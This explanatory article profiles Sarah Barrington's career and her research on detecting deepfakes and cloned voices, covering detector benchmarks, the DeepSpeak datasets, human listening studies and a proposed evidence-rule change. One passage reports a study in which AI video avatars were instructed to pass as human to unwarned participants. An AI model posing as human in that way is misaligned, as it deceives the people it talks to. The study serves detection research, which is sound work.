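# Sarah Barrington: her career and research on deepfakes and cloned voices

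## From Cambridge engineering to Hany Farid's group at Berkeley

Sarah Barrington is a British engineer and AI researcher who studies how to tell real recordings from AI-generated ones, and how well people can do so unaided. Before taking up the subject, she worked in industry as a data scientist and co-founded two companies. In August 2026 she was a PhD candidate at the University of California, Berkeley's School of Information, advised by the computer scientist Hany Farid. Her publications cover programs that detect cloned voices, a large collection of real and fake video for training and testing such programs, and experiments on human listeners.

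Digital forensics is the analysis of images, audio and video to establish where they came from and whether someone altered or synthesised them. When Farid took up the subject around the turn of the century, the typical fake was a photograph edited by hand. Now it is a deepfake, which is audio, image or video that AI has made or altered so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. A voice clone is synthetic speech that a model produces in a particular person's voice from a sample of their speech. A well-known example is the robocall that reached New Hampshire voters in President Biden's voice. A detector is a program that classifies a recording as real or AI-generated.

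People and detectors both struggle with the newest deepfakes. In *DF26* (2026), Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues showed viewers silent five-second clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. Some clips were real and the others came from seven recent video generators. Viewers recognised 52.6% of the fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in two earlier collections, the second of which is Barrington's own DeepSpeak. They still did better than chance overall, because they also recognised 76.0% of the real clips. The team then tested nine published detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The best, at the setting where it misjudged real and fake clips equally often, got 35.9% of them wrong, about the same as the viewers' average error. Several others did no better than chance. According to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes*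 (2026), Farid said in July 2026 that deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he created.

### Cambridge, McLaren and two start-ups

Barrington studied engineering at Cambridge on a scholarship from the Institution of Mechanical Engineers. According to Fulbright's *Sarah Barrington*, a profile from the exchange programme that later funded her, she graduated with a first-class master's degree in manufacturing engineering. Ingenia's *Q&A*, an interview for the magazine of the Royal Academy of Engineering, lists her subject as general engineering. The two descriptions are consistent with the same course, because Cambridge engineers follow a common syllabus before they specialise, and Barrington has been an alumna of the university's Institute for Manufacturing since 2016. As a student she joined Cambridge University Eco Racing, a team that designs, builds and races a solar-powered car.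 Her summer jobs ranged from sustainability consulting to finance. Her favourite was an internship in McLaren's Applied division, which led to a job that she held for a few years.

Short biographies tend to be imprecise about which part of McLaren Barrington worked for. In the speaker biography on her *Contact & Enquiries* page, she gives her former employer as "McLaren Formula 1". But she told Ingenia that she worked in the Applied division, and she named McLaren Applied when she announced her Fulbright award. Fulbright describes her work at McLaren Applied Technologies as bringing machine learning techniques from Formula 1 into industries such as healthcare and energy. The evidence therefore supports McLaren Applied, and nothing in the more detailed accounts places her on the racing team.

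She told Ingenia that seeing those predictive models work outside racing drew her towards starting a business. She built a digital marketing business with a close friend and also worked on blockchain, the shared public ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies. One of her two start-ups was coyote.ai, which was acquired in 2019, according to SVIC Podcast's *Deepfake Detection*. She said the blockchain side joined a management consultancy in London, where she became part of the data science team, but it is unclear whether this was the 2019 acquisition. The consultancy was presumably Anmut, her last employer before Berkeley. Anmut specialises in helping organisations understand what their data is worth, its co-founder Andy Neely, a pro-vice-chancellor at Cambridge, told DataIQ.

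She came away from consultancy thinking that companies used far less advanced analytics than they could profit from, and that the parts of the job she enjoyed were the research. She applied to Berkeley, partly to be near Silicon Valley, and won the 2021-22 Elsevier Data Analytics Award from the US-UK Fulbright Commission. With the award, she went to the School of Information for a master's degree in information management and systems (MIMS), in the class of 2023, and then stayed for the PhD.

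### Research before forensics

Her first research at Berkeley was on online abuse, not deepfakes. For a course in 2021, she interviewed five women who had experienced it. She later summarised the results in her preprint *The Feasibility of Algorithmic Detection and Decentralised Moderation for Protecting Women* (2023), which Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity sponsored.

The women described abuse that could last a year or more, move between platforms and extend into the physical world. Two imbalances made it feel like a real threat. One was of volume, when interactions grew beyond the target's control, and the other was of information, when the abusers seemed to know more identifying facts about the target than she knew about them. Platforms offered tools for blocking an account or deleting a message, but these tools deal with one account or message at a time and don't account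 for the history between two people. The women therefore combined several measures into their own safety strategies.

Barrington turned these findings into a design for moderation software that the user would run instead of the platform. It would work on Twitter in four steps:

1. Take tweets from an existing collection of abusive messages, and guess the gender of each sender and target from their first names.
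2. Pair each sender with the accounts that the tweet mentions.
3. For each pair, count earlier abusive exchanges, compare how much personal information the two profiles display, and measure how many tweets flow in each direction.
4. When a new tweet fits one of these patterns, tell the user why and offer to block the sender or delete the incoming messages.

The preprint describes the design but does not test it, so there is no evidence on how often the software would flag the right people. Barrington acknowledged that collecting abusive tweets by keyword would miss subtler abuse, that the software had no access to private messages, where much abuse takes place, and that the name-based method recognised only two genders. Five interviews are enough to suggest what to measure but too few to show how common each pattern is.

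A second project was about non-fungible tokens (NFTs), blockchain entries that serve as certificates of ownership for a digital item, often an image. The blockchain preserves the certificate, but the certificate often holds only a link to the image, and the image disappears if its host goes offline. In *The 'Fungibility' of Non-Fungible Tokens* (2022), Barrington and Nick Merrill, a researcher at the same cybersecurity centre, set out to measure how often buyers run that risk.

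Barrington and Merrill took Ethereum blockchain records from April to September 2021, covering 7,020,950 tokens under 9,292 contracts. For each contract whose code they could read, they looked up on the blockchain where the item was stored and sorted the results by type of host. About 45% of tokens relied on private websites or commercial cloud storage, which they classed as non-permanent. Another 40% used storage they classed as permanent, and for the last 15% they could not get a usable result. Without those, the non-permanent share rises to 53%.

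Two of their choices affect how reliable the 45% figure is. They queried one token per contract and assumed the others used the same kind of storage, which held in all 188 contracts they checked. They also counted IPFS, a peer-to-peer file network, as permanent, although it also depends on somebody continuing to host the file. Because of this second choice, the figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

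The NFT preprint is also the first sign of a link to Farid. To check whether an image was unique, Barrington and Merrill suggested perceptual hashing, which reduces an image to a short fingerprint that a computer can match against later uploads. Their example was PhotoDNA, which Farid developed with Microsoft Research to find and remove known images of child sexual abuse.

### Farid and his group

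Barrington entered the field after Farid gave a guest lecture in one of her Berkeley classes. She told the story, without dating the lecture, in *Sarah Barrington*, an interview on the website of GetReal, a company Farid co-founded. She had spent her career developing machine learning methods, and the lecture showed her that the same methods could be used in digital forensics, with consequences for misinformation and criminal justice. When Ingenia asked for her biggest achievement, she chose her admission to the PhD programme to work with Farid.

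Farid trained in both computing and the study of perception. According to Dartmouth's *Professor Hany Farid*, he earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of Pennsylvania in 1997, spent two years in brain and cognitive sciences at MIT, and taught at Dartmouth College from 1999 until he moved to Berkeley in 2019. At Dartmouth he developed methods for detecting subtle traces of tampering in images, and federal investigators and courts came to use such methods to check evidence. Dartmouth News' *Hany Farid to Receive McGuire Prize for Societal Impact* (2025) credits him with pioneering digital forensics and writing the first comprehensive guide to authenticating digital images, *Photo Forensics*. Dartmouth is not a neutral judge of its own former professor, but PhotoDNA alone would make him a major figure.

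Barrington's doctoral work has the same combination. In part of it she builds detectors, and in the rest she tests people. In one early project, she and Farid compared ways of estimating a person's height and weight from a single photograph. A 3D modelling program kept failing on certain pictures, and she assumed that her code had a bug. Farid told her, "It's a feature, not a bug," because the failures revealed that 3D methods work poorly on some body poses. She has called this her favourite quotation from him, and learned from it that a side result can teach more than the original question.

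Her other collaborators have come from several disciplines. In 2023, she built her first detectors for cloned voices with Romit Barua and Gautham Koorma. *The DeepSpeak Dataset* (2024) describes a video collection she made with Farid and Maty Bohacek of Stanford. Emily Cooper, a vision scientist then at Berkeley's school of optometry, worked with Barrington and Farid on the listening study, which found that people cannot consistently identify AI-generated voices, according to CITRIS's *UC Berkeley team combats deepfakes with data-driven solution*. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler presented that result to lawyers in a 2025 article on voice evidence in court, written with Barrington, Cooper and Farid.

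### GetReal

Barrington has also worked as a research scientist at GetReal Security, where Farid is co-founder and chief science officer, according to Tech Policy Press' *Hany Farid*. The company uses computer vision and AI to look for biological and physical inconsistencies in suspect media. Barrington was already Farid's doctoral student when the company began, and she saw it grow from a group of four. Much of its work concerns digital identity, such as verifying that the person on a call is who they claim to be. It also works on misinformation in news and supports law enforcement.

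Barrington focused on audio in Farid's group. She recalled that the group had at first worked only on images and video, and turned to audio once it realised that fake audio was overtaking fake video in quality.

GetReal gives both of them a commercial interest in their subject. A company that sells detection software benefits when customers believe that their staff cannot spot a fake and that software can, and Barrington's academic papers bear on both beliefs. This makes outside evidence more valuable, though it is no reason to dismiss her results. The study by Shykula and colleagues, who work mainly at Ukrainian and Czech institutions, supports the first belief and offers little evidence for the second. But they tested published research detectors rather than GetReal's product, so their results do not show how well the company's software performs.

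### Where she works now

RWC Pulse, a local news outlet in Redwood City, California, described Barrington as a PhD candidate at the Berkeley School of Information and Farid as her adviser there in an interview published on 27 August 2026, the most recent dated account of her position. A PhD candidate at an American university has normally passed the qualifying examinations but not finished the dissertation. Pondering AI's 2026 podcast page, *Verifiably Authentic with Sarah Barrington*, also describes her as a PhD candidate and places her in Farid's laboratory.

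By August, though, Farid had changed universities. Dartmouth's president, Sian Leah Beilock, announced at a prize ceremony in February 2026 that he would rejoin the faculty in July (Dartmouth, *Hany Farid Awarded McGuire Prize for Digital Forensics Work*, 2026). His Dartmouth department now lists him as a professor of computer science and gives 2026 as the year of his return. Resmer was therefore right to call him a Dartmouth professor in October in the Vermont newspaper Seven Days (*Digital Forensics Expert Hany Farid Vets Deepfakes at Vermont Tech Jam*, 2026). Cooper, who is married to Farid, was due to move with him and take a post in cognitive science.

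The August interview suggests that Farid has continued to supervise Barrington after his move, but it is not clear whether he remains her formal adviser or whether someone at Berkeley now shares the role. No dated account since August confirms that she has graduated or taken a new job. She told Ingenia that she had "probably two years left" of the PhD, and Barrington (2025), in *Featured in the Royal Academy of Engineering Ingenia Magazine*, linked to that interview in April 2025, which would put the end of her doctorate in about 2027. It is also unclear whether she still works at GetReal, because the company's interview with her is undated and the August article does not mention the job.

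## Detecting cloned voices and building the DeepSpeak dataset

The voice detectors that Barrington built with Barua and Koorma began as a master's project. When the three approached Farid in early 2022, he told them not to worry about fake audio because voice cloning was still poor. Within months, cloning had become "shockingly good", and he later said "I was wrong", according to UC Berkeley's account of the project. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (Barrington, Barua and colleagues, 2023), with Farid as fourth author, compared three ways of telling a real voice from a clone.

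### Three ways to detect a cloned voice

All three methods work in two stages. A program reduces each recording to a set of numbers called features. A classifier then learns from labelled examples which values go with real speech and which with cloned speech.

The perceptual features measure properties visible in a plot of the sound wave. The team compared real and cloned recordings of the same sentences and noticed that the real speakers paused more and varied more in volume than the clones. They defined a pause as 100 consecutive samples, about six milliseconds, in which the average amplitude stayed below 0.5% of the recording's peak. Pauses filled 27% of the average real recording and 14% of the average clone. Four features measure the pauses' share of the recording, their number, their average length and how much that length varies. Two more measure the average amplitude and how fast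 it changes.

The spectral features are more general. An existing audio-analysis library, openSMILE, calculates 6,373 statistics for each recording, and the team kept the 20 most useful.

The learned features come from TitaNet, a neural network that Nvidia trained to recognise speakers. TitaNet turns raw audio into an embedding, a list of 192 numbers that represents a voice. Similar voices have similar embeddings. Nobody chose what each number measures. Nvidia had not trained TitaNet to spot fakes, so it was unclear whether the embeddings of clones would differ from those of real speakers.

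The team fed each set of features to two kinds of classifier. Logistic regression multiplies every feature by a learned weight and adds up the results to estimate the probability that a clip is fake. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. The team trained both on 60% of the clips, using 20% for tuning and 20% for the final test.

They reported the equal error rate, a detector's error rate when it misjudges real and cloned speech equally often. Guessing gives 50%. The single-speaker tests used clips of one woman reading from non-fiction books. Her clones came from two commercial services, ElevenLabs and Uberduck, and from WaveFake, a research collection made with seven synthesis programs. The test with many speakers used TIMIT, a standard collection of American speakers reading set sentences. With logistic regression, the equal error rates were:

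| Test | Perceptual | Spectral | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One speaker, ElevenLabs | 24.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| One speaker, Uberduck | 47.2% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| One speaker, WaveFake | 48.5% | 19.7% | 3.3% |
| One speaker, all three sources | 42.1% | 15.9% | 3.6% |
| One speaker, all three, with noise and compression | 44.8% | 28.2% | 13.2% |
| Many speakers, ElevenLabs | 13.1% | 3.0% | 0.0% |

The most accurate features are also the hardest to explain. An analyst can point to missing pauses on a plot but cannot say what a given number in an embedding means. The explainable features did barely better than chance on Uberduck and WaveFake, even though the speaker was the same as in the ElevenLabs test. The shortage of pauses was therefore specific to ElevenLabs's generator rather than common to all cloned speech.

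Noise and compression matter because a forger can add them on purpose, and ordinary file conversion can add them by accident. For this test, the team left a quarter of the clips untouched, added noise to a quarter, compressed a quarter and did both to the rest. The 13.2% error rate for learned features includes the untouched clips, so it probably understates the error on degraded ones.

ElevenLabs' own detector did better than the team's on ElevenLabs clones. It made no mistakes on 100 degraded clips, while the team's learned features averaged 95.8% accuracy. But the ElevenLabs detector failed on clones from Uberduck and WaveFake, which the team's detector could catch.

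These results date from 2023. Every clone in the tests came from a generator that had also supplied training clips, so the near-zero errors are little evidence of generalisation, a detector's ability to stay accurate on recordings and generators absent from its training data. The team found that errors tended to rise as they added generators. A harder test needed newer fakes and more varied real recordings.

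### What DeepSpeak contains

In *Releasing The DeepSpeak Dataset*, Barrington wrote that she, Maty Bohacek and Farid had grown tired of the usual deepfake datasets, which she described as poor in quality, limited and made without people's consent. They released the first version of their own dataset, DeepSpeak, in August 2024 and expanded it in 2025. Barrington and colleagues presented it in June 2026 as a Findings poster at CVPR, a major computer vision conference.

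The 500 participants were US residents and native English speakers who agreed to appear in a public dataset. Each received $7 to respond to 32 to 35 prompts on camera, using their own equipment. They read some sentences aloud, answered questions freely and performed simple actions. Barrington and colleagues collected more than 50 hours of real footage this way and added more than 50 hours of deepfakes. Barrington and Farid also used recordings from the dataset in their listening study.

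The fakes come from 14 video engines, counting variants of the same program separately, and fall into three types:

- A face-swap deepfake replaces the face in a video, from eyebrows to chin and cheek to cheek, with another person's. The dataset uses seven face-swap engines.
- A lip-sync deepfake changes only the mouth region, so that the person appears to speak the words of a different audio track. Four engines made these.
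- An avatar deepfake animates a single still image, using either another video or an audio track to drive the movement. Three engines made these.

Three commercial services, ElevenLabs, PlayAI and Speechify, cloned participants' voices from samples that averaged 30 seconds. The team used cloned speech in some of the lip-sync videos and real speech from a different recording of the same person in others.

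A face swap leaves the hair and the outline of the head unchanged, so it is most convincing when the two people already look alike. Forgers therefore choose actors who resemble their targets, and the team did the same with its participants. They took five video frames of each person, computed an embedding of each frame with CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, and averaged the five embeddings. A clustering program then paired people whose averages were close together. The swapping engine received a video of one person and a single frame of the other, and the team's software skipped frames in which the eyes were closed.

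They preferred CLIP to ArcFace, a face-recognition model, because CLIP's pairs looked better to them for women and people of colour. CLIP's pairs were also closer by 4% and 6% on two automatic measures of similarity. The advantage is small, but it shows that a general image model was good enough for choosing the pairs.

### How existing detectors performed on it

Barrington and colleagues tested four video detectors as released, then trained each design from scratch on DeepSpeak. No one appeared in both the training and test videos, so a detector could not succeed by recognizing faces from training. Each cell below gives the share of real clips, then of fake clips, that the detector classified correctly.

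| Detector | Its original test data | DeepSpeak, as released | DeepSpeak, after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqNet | 97.1% / 88.3% | 65.3% / 15.4% | 77.3% / 69.9% |
| GenConViT ED | 57.3% / 98.2% | 88.5% / 39.1% | 90.5% / 90.7% |
| GenConViT VAE | 56.7% / 98.2% | 88.5% / 39.2% | 91.1% / 96.4% |
| LipFD | 97.9% / 69.1% | 98.8% / 3.5% | 71.8% / 77.1% |

As released, all four missed most of the fakes. LipFD's 3.5% slightly understates its ability, because it looks for mismatches between lips and sound, and a face swap that keeps its original soundtrack may contain none. Training on DeepSpeak helped every design, but the two GenConViT detectors trained on it recognised fewer than 5% of the real clips in their original test data as real. When they were trained on the old data and then on DeepSpeak, they still recognised fewer than 10% of those clips.

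The audio tests include a direct successor to the 2023 work, a detector that applies logistic regression to TitaNet embeddings. It recognised 99.4% of real clips as real on its original TIMIT and ElevenLabs data, and only 10.0% on DeepSpeak. It still caught 97.4% of the DeepSpeak fakes, but only because it labelled almost everything fake.

The mistakes were on real speech, so new generators cannot explain this failure. A more likely cause is that the classifier had learned what real speech sounds like from TIMIT's set sentences, whereas DeepSpeak's participants recorded themselves on whatever microphones they had.

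Retraining cut false alarms to 87 per 1,000 real clips, but the share of fakes caught fell to 89.1%. The team retrained only the classifier, not TitaNet, so TitaNet's embeddings must still have held much of the information needed to separate real from fake. Still, if a bank checked 1,000 genuine calls and 10 fake ones, the retrained detector would flag about 87 genuine calls and 9 fakes, so about nine in ten alarms would be false.

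AASIST, which works directly on the sound wave, did better than the embedding methods. Its accuracy fell from 99.5% on its original data to about 60% on DeepSpeak, then rose to 98.8% after training on DeepSpeak. A method that uses both sound and picture, comparing the words in the audio with an automatic lip-reading, correctly classified only 65.5% of real videos and 67.9% of fakes.

DeepSpeak is limited to English because good open-source engines for other languages were lacking. Every video is entirely real or entirely fake, so the dataset cannot be used to test whether a detector would notice a few altered words in a genuine recording. The team used only open-source video engines, so the dataset has no videos from commercial generators. The team will not knowingly license DeepSpeak for developing deepfake generators. They do not object to such development, but they do not want to contribute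 to the harms.

### What outside groups found

The two versions of DeepSpeak let other researchers measure how quickly a detector goes out of date. In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025), Richings, Leblanc and colleagues trained a video detector at the Alan Turing Institute in London on version 1.1. It caught 98.7% of that version's fakes but only 64.2% of those in version 2.0. They describe the two versions as six months of progress in generation apart, although the release dates they give, August 2024 and April 2025, are eight months apart.

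That fall has causes other than better fakes. Version 2.0 shows different people and includes avatars, a type of fake that was new to the detector. Some of the loss also came from the detector's threshold for calling a clip fake. A standard measure of how well a detector separates real from fake is the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip. That chance fell only from 99.7% to 90.2%. A better threshold could therefore have caught some of the missed fakes, though choosing one requires examples of the new material.

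Richings and colleagues also estimated how much new material a developer needs. The old deepfake detector was a better starting point than a general image model when there were videos of only a few dozen people, but the general model was better with about 100 people or more. Most of the useful evidence was in single frames, though analysing how frames changed over time raised accuracy from 91.1% to 94.1% on a harder task in which the detector also had to name the type of fake.

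A high score can also come from an accidental pattern in the data. In *DeepFake Doctor*, Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach (2025) checked whether detectors could identify DeepSpeak's fakes from the silence at the start of a clip. Across the dataset's first version, silences were similar in real and fake videos, but very short ones were more common in the lip-sync fakes. They trained a detector that always started at the beginning of a clip, then cut the silence from the test videos. On the same separation measure, one version of the detector lost 5 points on one lip-sync engine and 8 on the other, so its score had depended partly on the silence.

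When they started each training clip at a random point, cutting the silence lowered scores on those engines by at most about two points. The flaw was also much milder than in FakeAVCeleb, an older and widely used collection, where the same test lowered some detectors' scores by more than 45 points on videos with fake audio. The flaw does not invalidate DeepSpeak's first version, but its users should start training clips at random points.

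Tests on DeepSpeak have also revealed methods that work on one dataset but not on another. *EMO-BOOST* (2026) added information about emotion to the detector from *DeepFake Doctor* and tested it on types of fake absent from its training data. With this information, the detector had the best average result on FakeAVCeleb, but on DeepSpeak's second version its average was slightly lower than without it.

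Later studies with other data found the same weakness, but its size depends heavily on which generator is missing from training. In *MOZAIC*, Raza, Hafez and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to tell whether the picture, the voice, both or neither was fake. The best detector scored 98.4%, but only 78.3% when its training data excluded FaceFusion, a face-swap program also used in DeepSpeak. Leaving out either of two programs that generate the whole frame lowered the same detector's score by less than one point. The researchers had given every clip the same opening silence, so differences in that silence cannot explain the 98.4% score.

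Newer training data can help, but not reliably. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best of their nine detectors on clips from one recent generator at a time. Training on HunyuanVideo clips raised its average on the separation measure from 76.0% to 82.3%, and it scored at least 93% on three of the four commercial generators, none of which were in its training data. Training on LTX clips instead lowered the average to 72.3%.

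Their viewers' results also suggest that parts of DeepSpeak are becoming outdated faster than others. Among its lip-sync fakes, people caught 83% of those made with Diff2Lip but only 45% of those made with LatentSync. Fakes from the newest generators can be even harder to spot. When LTX animated a still frame from a real video, viewers called the result fake 25% of the time, almost as often as they wrongly called real clips fake. Several detectors did comparatively well on those clips, so programs can detect traces of fakery that people miss.

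### Live avatars and Farid's doubts

In June 2026 the team turned to conversational fakes made with commercial video services. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026) describes 200 recorded video calls, totaling 37 hours, between paid participants and AI avatars from HeyGen and Tavus. The team instructed the avatars to pass as human and did not warn the participants.

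Afterwards, 80.5% of people said they had realized within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI, and 1% said they never had. They were asked how long it took them to realize this, which revealed that it was an AI, so the 80.5% figure may be too high. The avatars also took an average of 3.8 seconds to reply, a weakness that developers will presumably fix.

Existing detectors did worse. On HeyGen's avatars, the best audio detector had an equal error rate of 23% and the best video detector had one of 33%. The same video detector's rate on Tavus's avatars was 72%, worse than guessing. A program that examined only the transcript did best, with 8% on HeyGen and 23% on Tavus. Wording may therefore be a better clue than sound or picture in a live call, at least while a language model is choosing the words. It would not help detect a criminal who speaks his own words through a cloned voice and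 a swapped face.

Farid's public remarks in 2026 are consistent with these results. In June, PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) reported that the rise of deepfakes had left him unsure of his own skill. In July he admitted that fakes now evade tools he created, and Iowa Public Radio ran the admission under a headline about him no longer trusting his own eyes. In October he estimated that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. His remark about the tools has firmer support than this estimate, since researchers in several countries have measured the same kind of failure in other detectors.

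## How well people judge bodies and voices, and what courts should do

Before Barrington tested how people judge cloned voices, she and Farid tested how well people judge bodies. A security camera may show a suspect's build but not a usable face, so investigators may try to estimate height and weight instead. *A comparative analysis of human and AI performance in forensic estimation of physical attributes*, published in Scientific Reports in 2023, compared estimates by experts and non-experts with estimates from AI, computer vision and 3D modelling. In her announcement, *Published in Nature Scientific Reports*, Barrington (2023) said that the study had taken more than a year and called the results surprising.

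Estimating height and weight from a photograph is hard because the image does not record absolute size. A tall person far from the camera and a short person close to it can fill the same number of pixels. People's measurements also change. *On the Feasibility of 3D Model Based Forensic Height and Weight* (Thakkar, 2021), earlier work from Farid's group, notes that a person can shrink by up to 1.9 cm over a day as the spine compresses. Apparent height can vary by up to 6 cm as someone walks. Weight fluctuates too, and clothes, shoes and hats hide the body's outline.

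A 3D method must estimate a person's pose before measuring their body, because people look shorter when they bend or crouch. This probably explains why certain poses caused failures that Barrington first blamed on a bug in her code. Thakkar, Pavlakos and Farid extended the 3D approach to a wider range of body sizes and improved on earlier results in *The Reliability of Forensic Body-Shape Identification* (2022). They still found it hard to identify a body shape from a single image containing nothing of known size.

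In a criminal case, a height estimate is therefore more useful for excluding suspects than for identifying one. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about 7 cm, so a band 6 cm wide around the average includes roughly a third of all men. An estimate that precise could rule out a very tall suspect, but it would leave far too many others to identify one man.

### The listening study

Barrington's next study of human judgement began with the Biden robocall. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in a cloned version of the president's voice, telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Paul Carpenter, a magician and hypnotist, received $150 for making the audio with ElevenLabs, whose voice cloning cost as little as $5 a month. Regulators fined Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, $6 million and Lingo Telecom, which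 transmitted it, $1 million. Most detectors analyse a recording afterwards, so the people who answered had to judge the voice by ear.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) tested how reliably listeners can tell cloned voices from real ones. Scientific Reports published the study in 2025. The team used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 DeepSpeak participants, with each person's first two recordings as the sample. Each clone then spoke the words of that person's other recordings, which gave the team a real and a fake version of every sentence. The clips averaged 5.4 seconds.

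The 604 listeners, all recruited online, each did one of two tasks, judging 40 items plus four attention checks. In the identity task, 304 people heard two clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices might be artificial. To make the comparison fair, the team paired each speaker with the one whose TitaNet embedding was most similar. The table gives the median share of pairs that listeners called the same person.

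| Pair of clips | "Same person" |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of the same speaker | 83.3% |
| Two clips of one clone | 100% |
| Real clips of two similar speakers | 11.1% |
| A real clip of one speaker and a clone of another | 3.6% |
| Clones of two different speakers | 0% |

Listeners were not simply inclined to answer "same", because they rarely did so for different speakers. They also almost never confused one person's clone with another person, so the clones kept the differences between speakers. But the clones were not perfect, as only 26.6% of listeners accepted every pair of a speaker and their clone, while 58.6% accepted every real pair from one speaker.

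The task measured how alike a clone and its original sounded. Listeners who said the two were the same person had correctly heard the resemblance, and had no reason to suspect a forgery. CITRIS's summary, that people spotted the difference only 20% of the time, makes the task sound like a test of detecting fakes.

The other 300 listeners knew some clips were fake. They heard two real and two cloned examples, then classified single clips as real or AI-generated. They correctly identified an average of 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones. Guessing would give 50%, and each average is uncertain by about one percentage point, so people can clearly hear some difference between the two.

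The difference people hear between real and cloned voices is too faint to rely on for any one recording. If half of a set of clips are clones, a clip that the average listener calls real has a 63% chance of being real. If only 10 clips in 1,000 are clones, the average listener would flag about 6 of them as clones, along with about 323 genuine clips. Listeners' accuracy also varied widely, and 21% did no better than chance on the clones.

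### What changed the results, and what the study left out

Listeners judged clips more accurately when the clips were longer and when the speaker was talking freely instead of reading aloud. In the main study the free answers also tended to be longer, so Barrington and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with 25 new clips and 30 new listeners. Median accuracy was 56.7% on scripted clips, 76.7% on unscripted clips and 83.3% on clips that combined both. Listeners again judged longer clips more accurately. But the difference between scripted and unscripted speech was not statistically significant, and neither length nor scripting had a significant effect when the team analysed them together. The follow-up supports the pattern but doesn't show whether length or scripting matters more.

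Longer clips did not help in the same way in the identity task. Across the same-speaker pairs, with or without a clone, people were more likely to answer "same person" when the clips were longer. More audio may therefore help an already suspicious listener notice an artificial voice, but there is no sign that it helps an unsuspecting listener notice that a familiar-sounding voice is a copy.

Listeners also often mentioned background noise as a clue, but the team found that it had no significant effect on accuracy. Six recordings were classified correctly by everyone who heard them. All six were real, five were unscripted, and they contained mouth clicks, hesitations such as "um", and audible noise. Such details can make a real voice convincing, but a recording without them is not necessarily fake.

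People might do better or worse on real calls than they did in the study. The speakers were strangers to the listeners, and people may do better with a relative's voice. The Biden call lasted 40 seconds, far longer than the average clip, which would also help the listener. But participants gave the clips their full attention, and someone answering an unexpected call may not. All the clones came from one service in 2024, so the study cannot establish how people would do with newer clones or those from other services.

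A larger study covers more of that variety. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) used an online game to collect 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people, with fakes from 138 speech systems. Players recognised 71.2% of fakes and 64.1% of real clips. They recognised 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, the closest match to Barrington's clones, which is almost exactly her figure. The two experiments used different speakers and recruited people differently, so this agreement is good evidence that her result was not specific to her set-up.

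However, Barrington's listeners more often accepted a fake than rejected a real voice, while the game's players did the reverse. Müller and Choong compared their results with those of a similar game from 2021, in which players recognised 72.9% of fakes and 72.7% of real clips. They concluded that people have become more sceptical of all recorded speech.

Growing distrust is plausible, but the comparison is weaker evidence for it than it appears. The 2026 game took its real clips from three collections, at least two of them newer than the 2021 game, so some of the genuine speech may have sounded stranger. The software also chose the more deceptive fakes more often and showed players the answer after each clip, which could have taught them to be suspicious. Whatever the cause, more than a third of judgements on genuine speech were wrong, and in court, mistaking real speech for fake matters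 as much as missing a forgery.

### Rule 901 and the word "may"

In *AI-Generated Voice Evidence Poses Dangers in Court*, published on the legal website Lawfare in March 2025, Wexler, Barrington and colleagues used the listening results to argue for changing the rules of evidence. The article opened with Gary Schildhorn, who answered the phone and heard what sounded like his son, panicked, saying he had been in a car accident and was in jail. A second caller, posing as a lawyer, explained how to pay a $9,000 bond. Schildhorn was preparing the payment when his real son called.

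If someone had offered a recording of that first call in an American federal court, Schildhorn could have testified that the voice was his son's, and that might have been enough to get the recording admitted. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, a party authenticates an item by presenting enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. This standard is low, and the judge does not have to believe the item is genuine.

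Rule 901(b) then lists examples of evidence that "satisfies" this requirement. One of them, Rule 901(b)(5), is the opinion of a witness who identifies a voice after hearing it at any time in circumstances that connect it with the alleged speaker. The witness need not be a parent or a close friend, so the study's use of strangers is less of a weakness here. A witness who has heard a voice once and then recognises it in a recording is in much the same position as a listener in the identity task.

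The article's main objection is to the word "satisfies". As Wexler and colleagues read the rule, a witness who recognises the voice has met the requirement, even if the other side produces reliable forensic proof that the recording is a clone. The judge would then arguably have to admit the recording. The other side could still present its proof to the jury, but could not have the recording excluded as inauthentic.

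They proposed that the list give examples of evidence that "may satisfy" the requirement. The judge could then consider the witness and the forensic proof together and exclude the recording if no reasonable jury could find it genuine. The change would be small, because the standard would stay low and the recording would normally still go to the jury where two competent experts disagreed. The amendment would apply to every kind of evidence on the list, because the authors thought the rule's other weaknesses affected physical evidence in general and needed no special fix for AI.

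The proposal assumes only that an honest witness can misidentify a voice, so it does not depend on the exact percentages. Schildhorn's experience illustrates this kind of mistake, and the identity task supports the assumption. The article overstates one result by saying that every clone in the study fooled a quarter of participants. Each listener heard only a fraction of the clones, about seven speaker-and-clone pairs if the six kinds of pair were equally common.

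### How often the problem arises

A federal case shows that a court may require little evidence that a recording is genuine. In USA v. Khalilian, the defence tried to exclude a recording of threats on the ground that it could be a deepfake. Prosecutors answered that a witness who knew the defendant's voice could identify it, and the judge replied, "That's probably enough to get it in," according to Audrey Mitchell, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website. But the defence had only raised the possibility that the recording was fake. In none of the cases Mitchell describes did a judge admit a recording because a witness recognised the voice, despite forensic proof that it was fake. The word "may" is meant to address that situation.

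Several of her cases show the opposite danger, the liar's dividend, in which people use the existence of fakes to cast doubt on genuine recordings. In Huang v. Tesla, the company would not confirm that a video of Elon Musk was authentic, arguing that his fame might make him a target for deepfakes. The court objected that this argument would let any public figure disown their own words. In the trial of Guy Reffitt over the January 6 riot, the judge let defence counsel question an FBI agent about AI manipulation of a video, although counsel had no evidence for the theory.

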